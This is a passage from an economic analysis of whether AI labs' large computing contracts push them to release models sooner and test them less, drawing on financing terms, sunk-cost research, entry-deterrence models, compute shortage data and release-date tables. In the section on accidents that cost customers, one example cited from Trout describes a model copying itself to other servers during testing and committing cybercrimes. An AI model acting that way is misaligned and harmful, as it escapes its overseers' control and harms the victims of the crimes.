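OpenAI looks more exposed. The Information reported that its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion, with an operating margin of around −122%, which implies an operating loss of roughly $7 billion in three months. Augment repeats the reported figures but cautions that they are unaudited. Releasing a model late might discourage the investors who cover these losses, but so might a serious accident. Trout suggests that OpenAI's backers could respond to a large damages bill by withdrawing, which could force the company into bankruptcy. Dependence on investors gives OpenAI reasons both to hurry and to be careful. But an accident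 is much less likely than a disappointing quarter, and managers may give it less thought.

### Milestones set by investors and lenders

Financing that depends on a target can make a short delay very expensive. For example, a lender might agree to provide $5 billion only if the firm reaches a revenue target by 31 December. If the firm is just short of the target, a week's delay could cost it the whole loan. The same delay would not affect the loan if the firm were far ahead of the target or too far behind to reach it.

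The terms that Anthropic and its suppliers have disclosed don't create much of this pressure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon's credit for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, and expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock-market listing. Releasing a model early would not make the money available any sooner. But the deliveries also add capacity for Anthropic to fill, so Anthropic could face more pressure to find customers just as the loan becomes available.

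Part of Google's financing depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. The invented firm has annual revenue of $5.5 billion to $7 billion, so the $30 million it loses from a week's delay is about 0.5% of that. The delay would make it miss a yearly target only if it would otherwise have barely met it. The loss would be about four times as large relative to a quarterly target. OpenAI's financing terms are mostly private and could include stricter targets or release dates.

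Investors may put pressure on managers even without a formal milestone. The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, argues that executives stay in their jobs for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so organisations struggle to prioritise preventing very rare accidents. A fixed computing bill could add to this pressure by lowering profits in any quarter when new capacity arrives before there are customers to use it. But executives would feel some of this pressure even at a firm with no computing contracts.

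### The psychology of sunk costs

People often break the textbook rule. In an experiment published by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer in 1985, a theatre at Ohio University sold season tickets for the same plays at full price to some customers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price attended 4.11 plays on average, about 25% more than the roughly 3.3 attended by those with a discount, according to Leadership IQ's *The Sunk Cost Fallacy*. Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to people not wanting to seem wasteful.

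Barry Staw found a related effect in 1976. He asked business students to divide research money between two parts of a company, and then told some of them that the part they had favoured was doing badly. Students gave the failing part more money if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had chosen it. An executive who signed a huge computing contract might likewise feel a personal need to show that signing it was a good decision.

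*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) finds that even experienced managers make the mistake. It studies takeovers in which the buyer had promised a fixed number of its own shares, so stock-market movements between the agreement and its completion changed the final cost for reasons unrelated to the quality of the business. Buyers for whom these movements raised the cost to the 75th percentile were 8% to 9% less likely to sell the business later than buyers at the 25th. The effect was strongest while the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge.

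*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) reports contrary evidence from the laboratory. People playing for real money were *less* likely to continue a project when they had already invested more, while people asked about imaginary investments showed the usual bias. This casts doubt on evidence from hypothetical questions, such as Arkes and Blumer's finding that 85% of people said they would finish a doomed aircraft project after hearing how much it had already cost. It casts less doubt on the theatre experiment and the takeover study, where people had really paid.

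The theatre experiment is the closest to idle computing, because in both cases someone has paid in advance for something they can choose whether to use. A manager with the same bias might serve customers with idle chips even when they would be better used for research. The bias could also make executives reluctant to abandon a model that tests badly after they have spent billions training it, whether they rented the chips by the hour or for ten years.

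One could test for sunk-cost bias by comparing two firms with the same idle capacity, similar products and plenty of cash, one of which had agreed to pay twice as much for its chips. Under the cost-of-delay formula, both would release their models at the same time. If the firm with the larger bill consistently released sooner, sunk-cost bias would be a likely reason. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI labs, and most of the necessary information is private.

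### Capacity built to deter rivals

A firm may also buy more computing than it needs to discourage competitors. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could hold idle capacity as a threat to increase output and push prices down if a rival entered the market. A lab that held chips for this purpose would have a reason to leave them idle, since chips already serving customers could not be used to increase output.

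In reply, Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked whether the firm would actually carry out the threat. In his model, as the university lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* describe it, the established firm first chooses its capacity, a possible rival then decides whether to enter, and finally the firms choose how much to sell. Capacity costs r per unit, and running it costs w per unit. Another unit therefore costs the established firm only w while it has spare capacity, but w + r once it has to build more. A take-or-pay contract has the same effect, because it makes extra computing cheap up to the amount the firm has agreed to buy.

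Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and both r and w are 20. With no threat of entry, the established firm would build 30 units of capacity. If it builds 32 and a rival enters, it will use all 32, because they are cheap to run. The rival's best response is to sell 14 units, which earn it 196 before set-up costs. Against 30 units, the rival could have earned 225. If set-up costs are 210, the extra two units keep the rival out.

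Building 50 units wouldn't deter the rival any better, because the rival would know that after entry the established firm would make the most money by running only about 33 of them. In Dixit's model, a firm therefore doesn't build capacity that it would leave idle. In the example, the firm uses all 32 units even if the rival stays out, and charges less than it would have with 30.

Under other assumptions, firms can still hold idle capacity. The lecture notes report that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) found it could occur under unusual patterns of demand, in which a firm responds to a rival's expansion by expanding too. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Kovenock and colleagues, 1995) reaches a similar result for firms that choose their capacity in turn and then compete on price. Large commitments can also work against an established firm. In Ramey's *Capacity,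 Entry, and Forward Induction*, a newcomer makes such a large commitment that the established firm prefers to leave. To prevent this, the established firm usually has to build less capacity at the start.

Some AI contracts would suit Dixit's strategy. A commitment deters rivals only if they know about it and the firm can't easily reverse it. The minimum payments in Anthropic's filing meet both conditions, but the company's cancellable SpaceX lease doesn't. The labs' main competitors are also already in the market, so a commitment can't keep them out, although a large one might still discourage a rival from expanding. Amodei has given a simpler reason for buying so much computing, saying that customers would go elsewhere if Anthropic ran short. Even if deterrence is part of the motive, Dixit's model is about how much a firm sells and at what price, so it supports the idea that contracts lead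 to wider deployment but gives no reason to expect less testing.

### Accidents that cost a firm customers

An unsafe product can drive customers away, so even a firm that cares only about profit has a reason to test. A fixed computing bill makes this reason stronger. Suppose the 40% of harm in the earlier example covers only compensation, and that after an accident the firm would also lose 20 units of sales each week for a year. If the firm pays for computing by use, its bill falls when customers leave, so the lost sales reduce its profit by $520 million. If it has a take-or-pay contract and no other use for the chips, the lost sales reduce its profit by $1.56 billion.

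The tests cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point, so they are worth an extra $15.6 million to the firm with the take-or-pay contract. Its total gain from testing rises to $35.6 million, more than the $30 million cost of delay, so it decides to test after all. The decision changes only if customers stay away for at least about eight months. Take-or-pay contracts therefore raise both the cost of an accident and the cost of waiting, and either effect could be larger.

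*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how competition can encourage spending on safety. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win sales from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

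The AI company itself may spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but in the main version of the model the company isn't liable for accidents and benefits only through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it charges by subscription and negotiates half of the gains from each deal, and the agencies also do some safety training. If Tsoy's measure of how well the company's safety data transfers to the agencies' tasks is also one half, the company collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profits. It spends no more on safety, and often less, if it charges by the token, as AI labs usually do with business customers.

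In the model, total spending on safety never falls as the market grows, because the same training protects more sales. A lab that expects to fill large data centres may therefore have good reason to spend heavily on safety. But safety in the model costs only money and never delays a release, so a firm could behave exactly as Tsoy predicts and still refuse to wait another week for test results. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

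Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks that markets deal much better with frequent failures than with rare disasters. Customers notice frequent failures, such as a chatbot inventing facts, so a firm that fixes them gains an advantage over its rivals. Rare disasters give customers little to judge by, and many of the victims would never have bought the product. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. Preventing this might not bring the developer any sales.

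Trout argues that developers neglect such risks, citing news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have higher priority. Opinions about research priorities are weak evidence of how long firms test before release, and neither source shows that computing bills were the cause.

A disaster might still drive customers away from AI in general. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Rivals would suffer some of the lost sales, so the firm deciding whether to test has less reason to prevent the loss than it would if all the departing customers were its own.

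## Whether the contracted capacity is idle

A take-or-pay contract makes it more expensive to delay a release only if the firm has spare chips and no better use for them. Outsiders can't check this for Anthropic because its filing gives neither the share of contracted capacity that suppliers have delivered nor the share in use, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They want AI developers to publish their output, prices and unit costs, as US oil and gas producers already must. Without such figures, evidence about idle capacity has to come from prices, limits on customers, and what firms buy, rent out and shut down.

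### Signs of shortage

In the spring of 2026, several firms had too little computing capacity for their existing customers. Anthropic began limiting use of its tools at busy times in March, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (2026), and in April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day. On 20 April GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its AI coding assistant. A firm with spare chips would have little reason to turn away paying customers.

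In March, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other uses. If its contracted chips had been idle, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep Sora running, because generating video takes a lot of computing. OpenAI may also have thought that Sora earned too little, but closing it would have saved almost nothing if the chips had then stood unused.

OpenAI had just closed Sora to free up chips, so it probably didn't have many idle when it promised that spring to double its usage limits. It seems more likely that OpenAI saw a chance to win over customers from Anthropic, which was tightening its own limits. OpenAI may have planned to support the extra usage with chips that had previously run Sora.

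Cloud companies were running out of capacity too. Amazon's chief executive said in April that the company had nearly sold out of Trainium2, one of its AI chips, and that customers had already reserved a large part of Trainium4, due in 2027. The rent for Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, rose by about 30% between November 2025 and May 2026. Computing hardware normally loses value as it ages, so this rise suggests that customers couldn't get newer chips.

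High rental prices for chips weaken the claim even for a firm with spare chips, because in the spring of 2026 it could have rented them out at a rising price if its contract allowed that.

The best evidence of a shortage in the third quarter is the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on expensive short-term compute. A firm wouldn't normally pay extra for more chips while its own sat idle. It might if the idle chips were the wrong type, but Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, as Forlini describes. That makes a mismatch less likely, though some work may still run much better on one kind of chip.

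A firm might fill its data centres by rushing out products, so high utilisation alone doesn't disprove the claim that capacity commitments push firms to deploy faster and more broadly. Customers waiting for service and rising chip rental prices are better evidence against the claim, because they show that the firm could have filled its chips without releasing anything new.

### Signs of slack

Many of the world's AI chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the total sold by then at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, measured by peak speed. If chips take three months to go into service after sale, about 16 million of these were running, and if they take six months, about 12 million were, which leaves 20% to 40% not yet in service. These delays are assumptions and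 may be too long, since CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

Labs usually aren't paying for these chips yet, so delays in power, permits or equipment tend to leave the cloud company with the cost of the unused hardware and the lab short of compute. In spring 2026, chip shortages often caused the delays. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said there were too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction.

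In its estimates of training costs on Nvidia's H800 chip, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed in the main stage of training, and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from feedback on its own attempts. These low percentages reflect inefficiency in chips that are running, not idle time. They also show how much capacity better engineering could add. A lab that raised the figure from 20% to 30% would get 50% more work from its existing chips, the same gain as buying 50% more of them.

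A firm can also be short of computing by day and have too much at night. Suppose customers want 100 units for half of the day and 60 for the other half, and the firm has 90. It turns some customers away in the daytime and has 30 units spare at night, yet it uses 83% of its capacity on average. A new chatbot would mostly add to daytime demand. To use the spare units, the firm needs work that can wait until night, such as training.

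The clearest sign of weaker demand in late 2026 is Anthropic's slower growth. If a firm is accumulating idle chips, its revenue per dollar of compute should fall. Anthropic's spending on compute rose 77% between the second and third quarters, much faster than its revenue. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Some of the quarterly figures were calculated by subtraction.

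| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | About $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The high price of short-term compute could explain the entire fall in the third quarter. This would be the case if Anthropic bought none in the second quarter and paid about 50% more for it in the third than under its long-term contracts. The $5 billion would then have bought compute that normally costs $3.3 billion. At normal prices, Anthropic would have earned about $2.07 per dollar of compute, almost the same as in the spring. If it paid less than 50% extra, Anthropic had more compute for each dollar of revenue than before.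 It might have used that compute for research or to offer customers lower prices, or left some of it idle.

Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Idle chips would give a firm reason to cut prices, but so would lower costs or cheaper rivals. Sacra describes one rival, OpenAI, as cutting its prices aggressively.

Anthropic may have lost ground to competitors. Mowshowitz mentions users' dislike of several versions of its Opus model, concerns about how long it keeps data from its Fable model, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Customers who move to OpenAI add to the load on OpenAI's chips, so their leaving Anthropic would not be evidence of idle capacity across the industry. Mowshowitz also notes claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

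### Compute for customers and for research

Research already uses a large part of the labs' computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024 and divided it roughly equally between research and serving customers in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on research. The estimate is based on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, which would put those costs at $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treats all of these costs as compute, so the true share spent on serving customers may be a little lower. The underlying figures were projections from December 2025.

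The split for 2026 is much less certain. Herrera and Kahn give $2.4 billion for serving tokens in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, a total of $12.1 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.945 billion. Subtracting the third quarter's $9.863 billion from Sacra's nine-month total of $18.808 billion gives the same amount. The two Fortune figures therefore can't both be parts of that expense. The larger one may include salaries and other research costs.

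If the $2.4 billion figure is right, serving customers took about 27% of Anthropic's computing, and research and everything else took 73%. That would be a larger research share than in 2025, which is surprising given that revenue grew 14-fold over the period, so the figure may leave out some of the cost of serving customers.

The earlier estimate that a take-or-pay contract raises Anthropic's loss from a missed sale by only 17% assumes that the company spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers. If it had spent the whole $8.945 billion on them, it would have earned $1.82 per dollar of computing instead of nearly $6.80, and the contract would more than double the loss. The actual spending was probably between these two amounts, so the contracts could raise the loss by considerably more than 17%, but only when Anthropic has idle chips.

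### Other uses for spare chips

Research could absorb a fairly large fall in customer demand. Suppose a lab uses 40% of its compute for customers and 60% for research, as Anthropic did in 2025, and customers cut their use by a quarter. This would free 10% of the lab's compute, and research would have to grow by only a sixth to use it. Researchers can usually find more experiments to run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other research rather than for the final training runs of its models.

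Some capacity is harder to switch to research. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer its models to their own customers. Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control such capacity and so may be unable to use it for research. If demand fell, Anthropic could have chips that only these customers could use. The claim that committed capacity creates pressure to deploy would apply to those chips even if the company had plenty of research to do elsewhere.

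Putting spare chips into research doesn't necessarily slow releases in the long run. Firms use research compute several months before the resulting model reaches the public, so a lab that moves chips from serving customers to research today may have a stronger model to release next year.

A lab's staff can also use its models, including those it is holding back on safety grounds. But staff would have to use them an enormous amount to fill a data centre. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a biology project in which about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price on Sacra's list, those tokens would cost a customer $10,500. Anthropic was spending about $107 million a day on compute at the time, so it would have needed around ten thousand such projects a day to match that spending.

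Batch work is better suited to idle hours at night because customers send jobs that don't need an immediate answer, such as sorting a large archive of documents. Anthropic charges less for these jobs. It can run them on models it has already released and tested, so more batch customers would improve its utilisation without giving it a reason to release a new model sooner.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

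SpaceX had spare computing capacity in 2026 and rented it to a competitor. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and built two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease computing capacity at both to Anthropic. SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

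Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was roughly half of the compute that SpaceX's AI business had been using at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to about 615,000 H100s. The business continued training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, which it planned to expand to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

The lease doesn't prove that Colossus 1 had been idle, since SpaceX may have been using the chips for Grok and decided that Anthropic's rent was worth more. In either case, SpaceX could have filled the chips by giving Grok away more freely or launching new products, but it rented them out instead. Discussions of the claim about deployment pressure tend to leave out this option.

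The rent was high, at $1.25 billion a month. That would be about $5.70 an hour for the equivalent of one H100 if the deal covered only Colossus 1. The real price is lower because Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still have paid far more than the usual rate. At $15 billion a year, the lease cost more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

The two companies then extended the arrangement through further deals. Three years at the original rate would come to about $45 billion, but by October the possible total had risen to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google. Renting to other AI developers has become a regular part of its business, so the first lease did more than cover a few slow months.

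The SpaceX lease costs $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. If Anthropic classes it as short-term because of the notice period, the lease could also account for three-quarters of Anthropic's $5 billion in short-term spending in the third quarter.

Renting out the chips removed most of the pressure on SpaceX to use them for its own products. The lease probably still increased AI use overall, because the chips went to Anthropic, which sells AI to the public. But Anthropic already had more demand than it could meet, and it could use the extra computing to serve customers with its existing models.

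Anthropic's right to leave also limits the pressure on it. Under the terms in its October filing, it can give notice from early 2027, and would then owe about three months of rent on capacity it no longer needed. SpaceX would have to find another tenant or use the chips itself. If Anthropic left because demand had fallen everywhere, other tenants would be hard to find, and SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, might have a reason to release new products quickly.

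### The market for surplus compute

A lab that wants to rent out chips needs buyers, and there were many buyers outside the leading labs at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of how much compute five labs were using in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide.

| Lab | Compute in use, in H100-equivalents | Approximate share of world total |
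|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6–8% |
| SpaceX's AI business | 615,000 | 4–5% |

The individual estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other services. Together the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Other AI developers used some of the rest, as did services such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

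If Anthropic had tried to rent out a fifth of its compute at that time, it would have offered no more than about 2% of the world's supply. The market could probably have absorbed that without a large fall in rents. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A lab with 40% of the market that tried to rent out a fifth of its chips would be offering 8% of the world's supply, and would have to accept a much lower price. The option SpaceX used in 2026 could therefore be worth less to the largest labs by the end of the decade.

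### New capacity after 2026

During the shortage, labs were signing contracts for computing capacity that would arrive much later. Anthropic typically commits 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it was short of in the summer of 2026 were ones it had decided not to order in 2025. The same delay can also leave a lab with too many chips if demand fades before they arrive.

OpenAI expected the power capacity of its data centres to grow more than fivefold within two years, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to at least 10 at some point in 2027. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo, and some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 by the end of 2026. Broadcom expects demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to investment analysts at 22V Research (2026).

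Demand could grow quickly and still fall behind capacity. If a lab using 90% of its compute tripled its capacity while its workload doubled, it would then be using 60%.

As software improves, a lab needs more work to fill the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the industry's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore handle nearly 80% more agent work than a year earlier. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would grow about 2.3-fold in a year. The amount of work would grow faster than revenue if prices kept falling, and cheaper agents may lead people to use many more of them, so it isn't clear whether demand would keep up with capacity.

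The shortage could also last for years. In the spring of 2026, demand for the fast memory that AI chips need looked likely to exceed supply for at least three more years. TSMC, which makes most of the leading chips, takes two to three years to build a factory. The five largest cloud companies had tripled their combined investment since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year, but their hardware suppliers had increased theirs by only half, partly because they feared being left with idle factories. Some of the computing labs have contracted for may therefore arrive late. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more than it has signed for.

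A lab that loses customers to a rival during a general shortage can rent its chips to that rival. If demand falls across the industry, rents fall too, and research and the lab's own products become the main remaining uses. The claim is most likely to be right under those conditions. Most of the capacity Anthropic ordered in the autumn of 2026 is due to start arriving in late 2027 or early 2028, so those conditions could not apply to it before then.

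## Whether models are being released more often

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically waited about four months between flagship models in 2024 and early 2025. Since mid-2025 they have typically waited about two and a half months. The wait has barely changed since then, even though OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their computing commitments during this period.

### Counting the releases

The count covers general-purpose language models that a firm released to the public under a new name or version number and placed at the top of its range. It excludes cheaper models such as Google's Flash series, models built for coding, speech or images, and models reserved for approved customers, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A public preview counts as the release, so the finished version doesn't count again.

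The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, and where it has gaps, from ai-news-today and endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. The Anthropic dates from August 2025 to early September 2026 come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The date for Opus 4 comes from headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the other Anthropic dates are those of the company's launch announcements. The Google dates come from Google's developer log.

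The numbers in brackets are days since the same firm's previous flagship. Each gap belongs to the half-year in which it ended.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun (108) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9 Apr | 108 days (one gap) |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | o1-preview, 12 Sep (122) | None | None | 122 days (one gap) |
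| Jan–Jun 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb (168); o3, 16 Apr (48) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb (249); Opus 4, 22 May (87) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb (302); Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar (48) | 128 days |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug (113); GPT-5.1, 12 Nov (97); GPT-5.2, 11 Dec (29) | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug (75); Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep (55); Opus 4.5, 24 Nov (56) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov (238) | 75 days |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar (84); GPT-5.5, 23 Apr (49) | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb (73); Opus 4.7, 16 Apr (70); Opus 4.8, 28 May (42); Fable 5, 9 Jun (12) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb (93) | 70 days |
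| Jul–5 Dec 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul (77); GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep (56); GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov (75) | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (84); Fable 5.2, 9 Nov (69) | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct (236) | 76 days |

The sharp drop during 2025 depends partly on the rule about names. In late 2024 all three firms improved a flagship without renaming it: Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro in September, Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, and OpenAI finished o1 in December. If these three updates count, the median is 123 days for the second half of 2024 and 86 for the first half of 2025. The firms still sped up by that count, but earlier and more gradually.

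Other borderline cases matter less. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on 1 July 2026. Dating Fable 5 from its return changes the two medians for 2026 to 72 and 69 days. Google also released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, but it is unclear whether Neon ranks above Argon. OpenAI let selected customers try GPT-5.6 before its general release, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes a staged launch for GPT-6. Some customers therefore had these models earlier or later than the table suggests.

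### Leaving out small updates

Most of the flagships since mid-2025 are updates within a generation, such as GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.6. If only a new whole number counts, each firm releases about one flagship a year:

| Firm | Previous interval | Latest interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5: 877 days | GPT-5 to GPT-6: 392 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4: 444 days | Claude 4 to Claude 5: 383 days |
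| Google | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3: 286 days | Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: 329 days |

By this measure OpenAI sped up a lot, Anthropic sped up a little, and Google slowed down slightly. But the measure depends on version numbers, which firms choose themselves. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and could reasonably have called it a new generation. Google's slowdown disappears if Gemini 2 is counted from the release of its first Flash model, which came out eight weeks before the Pro version.

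Releases became more frequent in 2026, mainly because firms added cheaper models. Including those models, the three firms released general-purpose models with new names or numbers on 10 dates in the second half of 2025, and on at least 15 between July and 5 December 2026. Google alone released three Flash models in six weeks in summer 2026. Firms also change models without renumbering them. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record three adjustments to the style of its everyday ChatGPT model between February and May 2026.

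### Comparing releases with computing bills

If fixed bills make firms hurry, OpenAI should have sped up most, because its bill is the largest relative to its revenue. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's signed contracts are therefore about 18 times its annualised revenue, compared with about 10 times for Anthropic, calculated the same way. Google's parent, Alphabet, has a large profitable business and mostly receives money under such contracts.

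| Firm | Median gap in 2025 | Median gap in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97 days | 75 days | −23% |
| Anthropic | 75 days | 70 days | −7% |
| Google | 238 days | 165 days | −31% |

OpenAI sped up its releases more than Anthropic did, as the claim predicts, but Google, which has the lightest burden, sped up the most. Neither comparison is reliable. Google's 2026 figure rests on only two gaps between releases. Counting one more model can also change the result. Including GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, would lower OpenAI's 2026 median to 56 days.

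The timing of the contracts fits the claim poorly for Anthropic. Its median gap between model releases fell from 168 days in the first half of 2025 to 56 in the second half, before it signed its current agreement with Google or leased chips from SpaceX. In the second half of 2026, when it signed or amended contracts worth $245 billion, its gaps lengthened to 84 and 69 days. The timing fits somewhat better for OpenAI, which released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 soon after signing its $300 billion contract with Oracle in September 2025, although most of Oracle's capacity was still years away.

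Delivery dates would be a better test, but outsiders know few of them. The clearest case is Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, which brought a large block of chips into use in May and June 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, after the two shortest gaps between releases in its record. This fits the claim, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. Anthropic had been limiting its customers' usage that spring, and it may have had to wait for the SpaceX chips before offering a larger model to the public. In that case, the delivery made the releases possible without creating pressure to make them.

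Telling these two explanations apart requires monthly figures for chips delivered and chips in use, and the firms' original planned release dates. It would also help to find a data centre that opened late for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a missing power connection. If the firm then postponed a model that was ready, despite having enough other chips to serve it, that would support the pressure explanation. Without such cases, 28 gaps between releases at three firms can't establish that bills caused any change in release dates, especially since anything that affected the whole industry could have shortened the gaps at all three.

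### Answers to rivals' launches

The best-documented example of a firm hurrying a release involves a competitor. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. On 11 December the company released GPT-5.2, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, then a senior OpenAI executive, said the company had been working on the model for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

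The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also used the memo to postpone work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health, so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. A firm mainly worried about unused chips would have had little reason to delay agents, which use a lot of computing. The episode therefore suggests that the motive was rivalry rather than the computing bill, although losing users to Google would also have made the bill harder to pay.

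Launches by different firms often fall close together. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both came out on 22 September. A firm can respond to a rival's launch by bringing forward a model that is nearly ready, but it can't build a new one that quickly. Rivalry therefore explains why a firm launches in a particular week better than it explains why the firm has a new model ready every two or three months.

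### Cheaper versions of existing models

A firm can probably produce a cheaper model of similar ability more quickly than a much stronger one, and many recent releases are the cheaper kind. Twenty-six days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching it at a fifth of the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes that model as close to Fable 5 in ability at half the price.

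Flagship models have also become cheaper. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic cut its price for a million tokens of input from $10 to $8, and for the same amount of output from $50 to $40. Eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, also a 20% cut (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), which looks like price competition.

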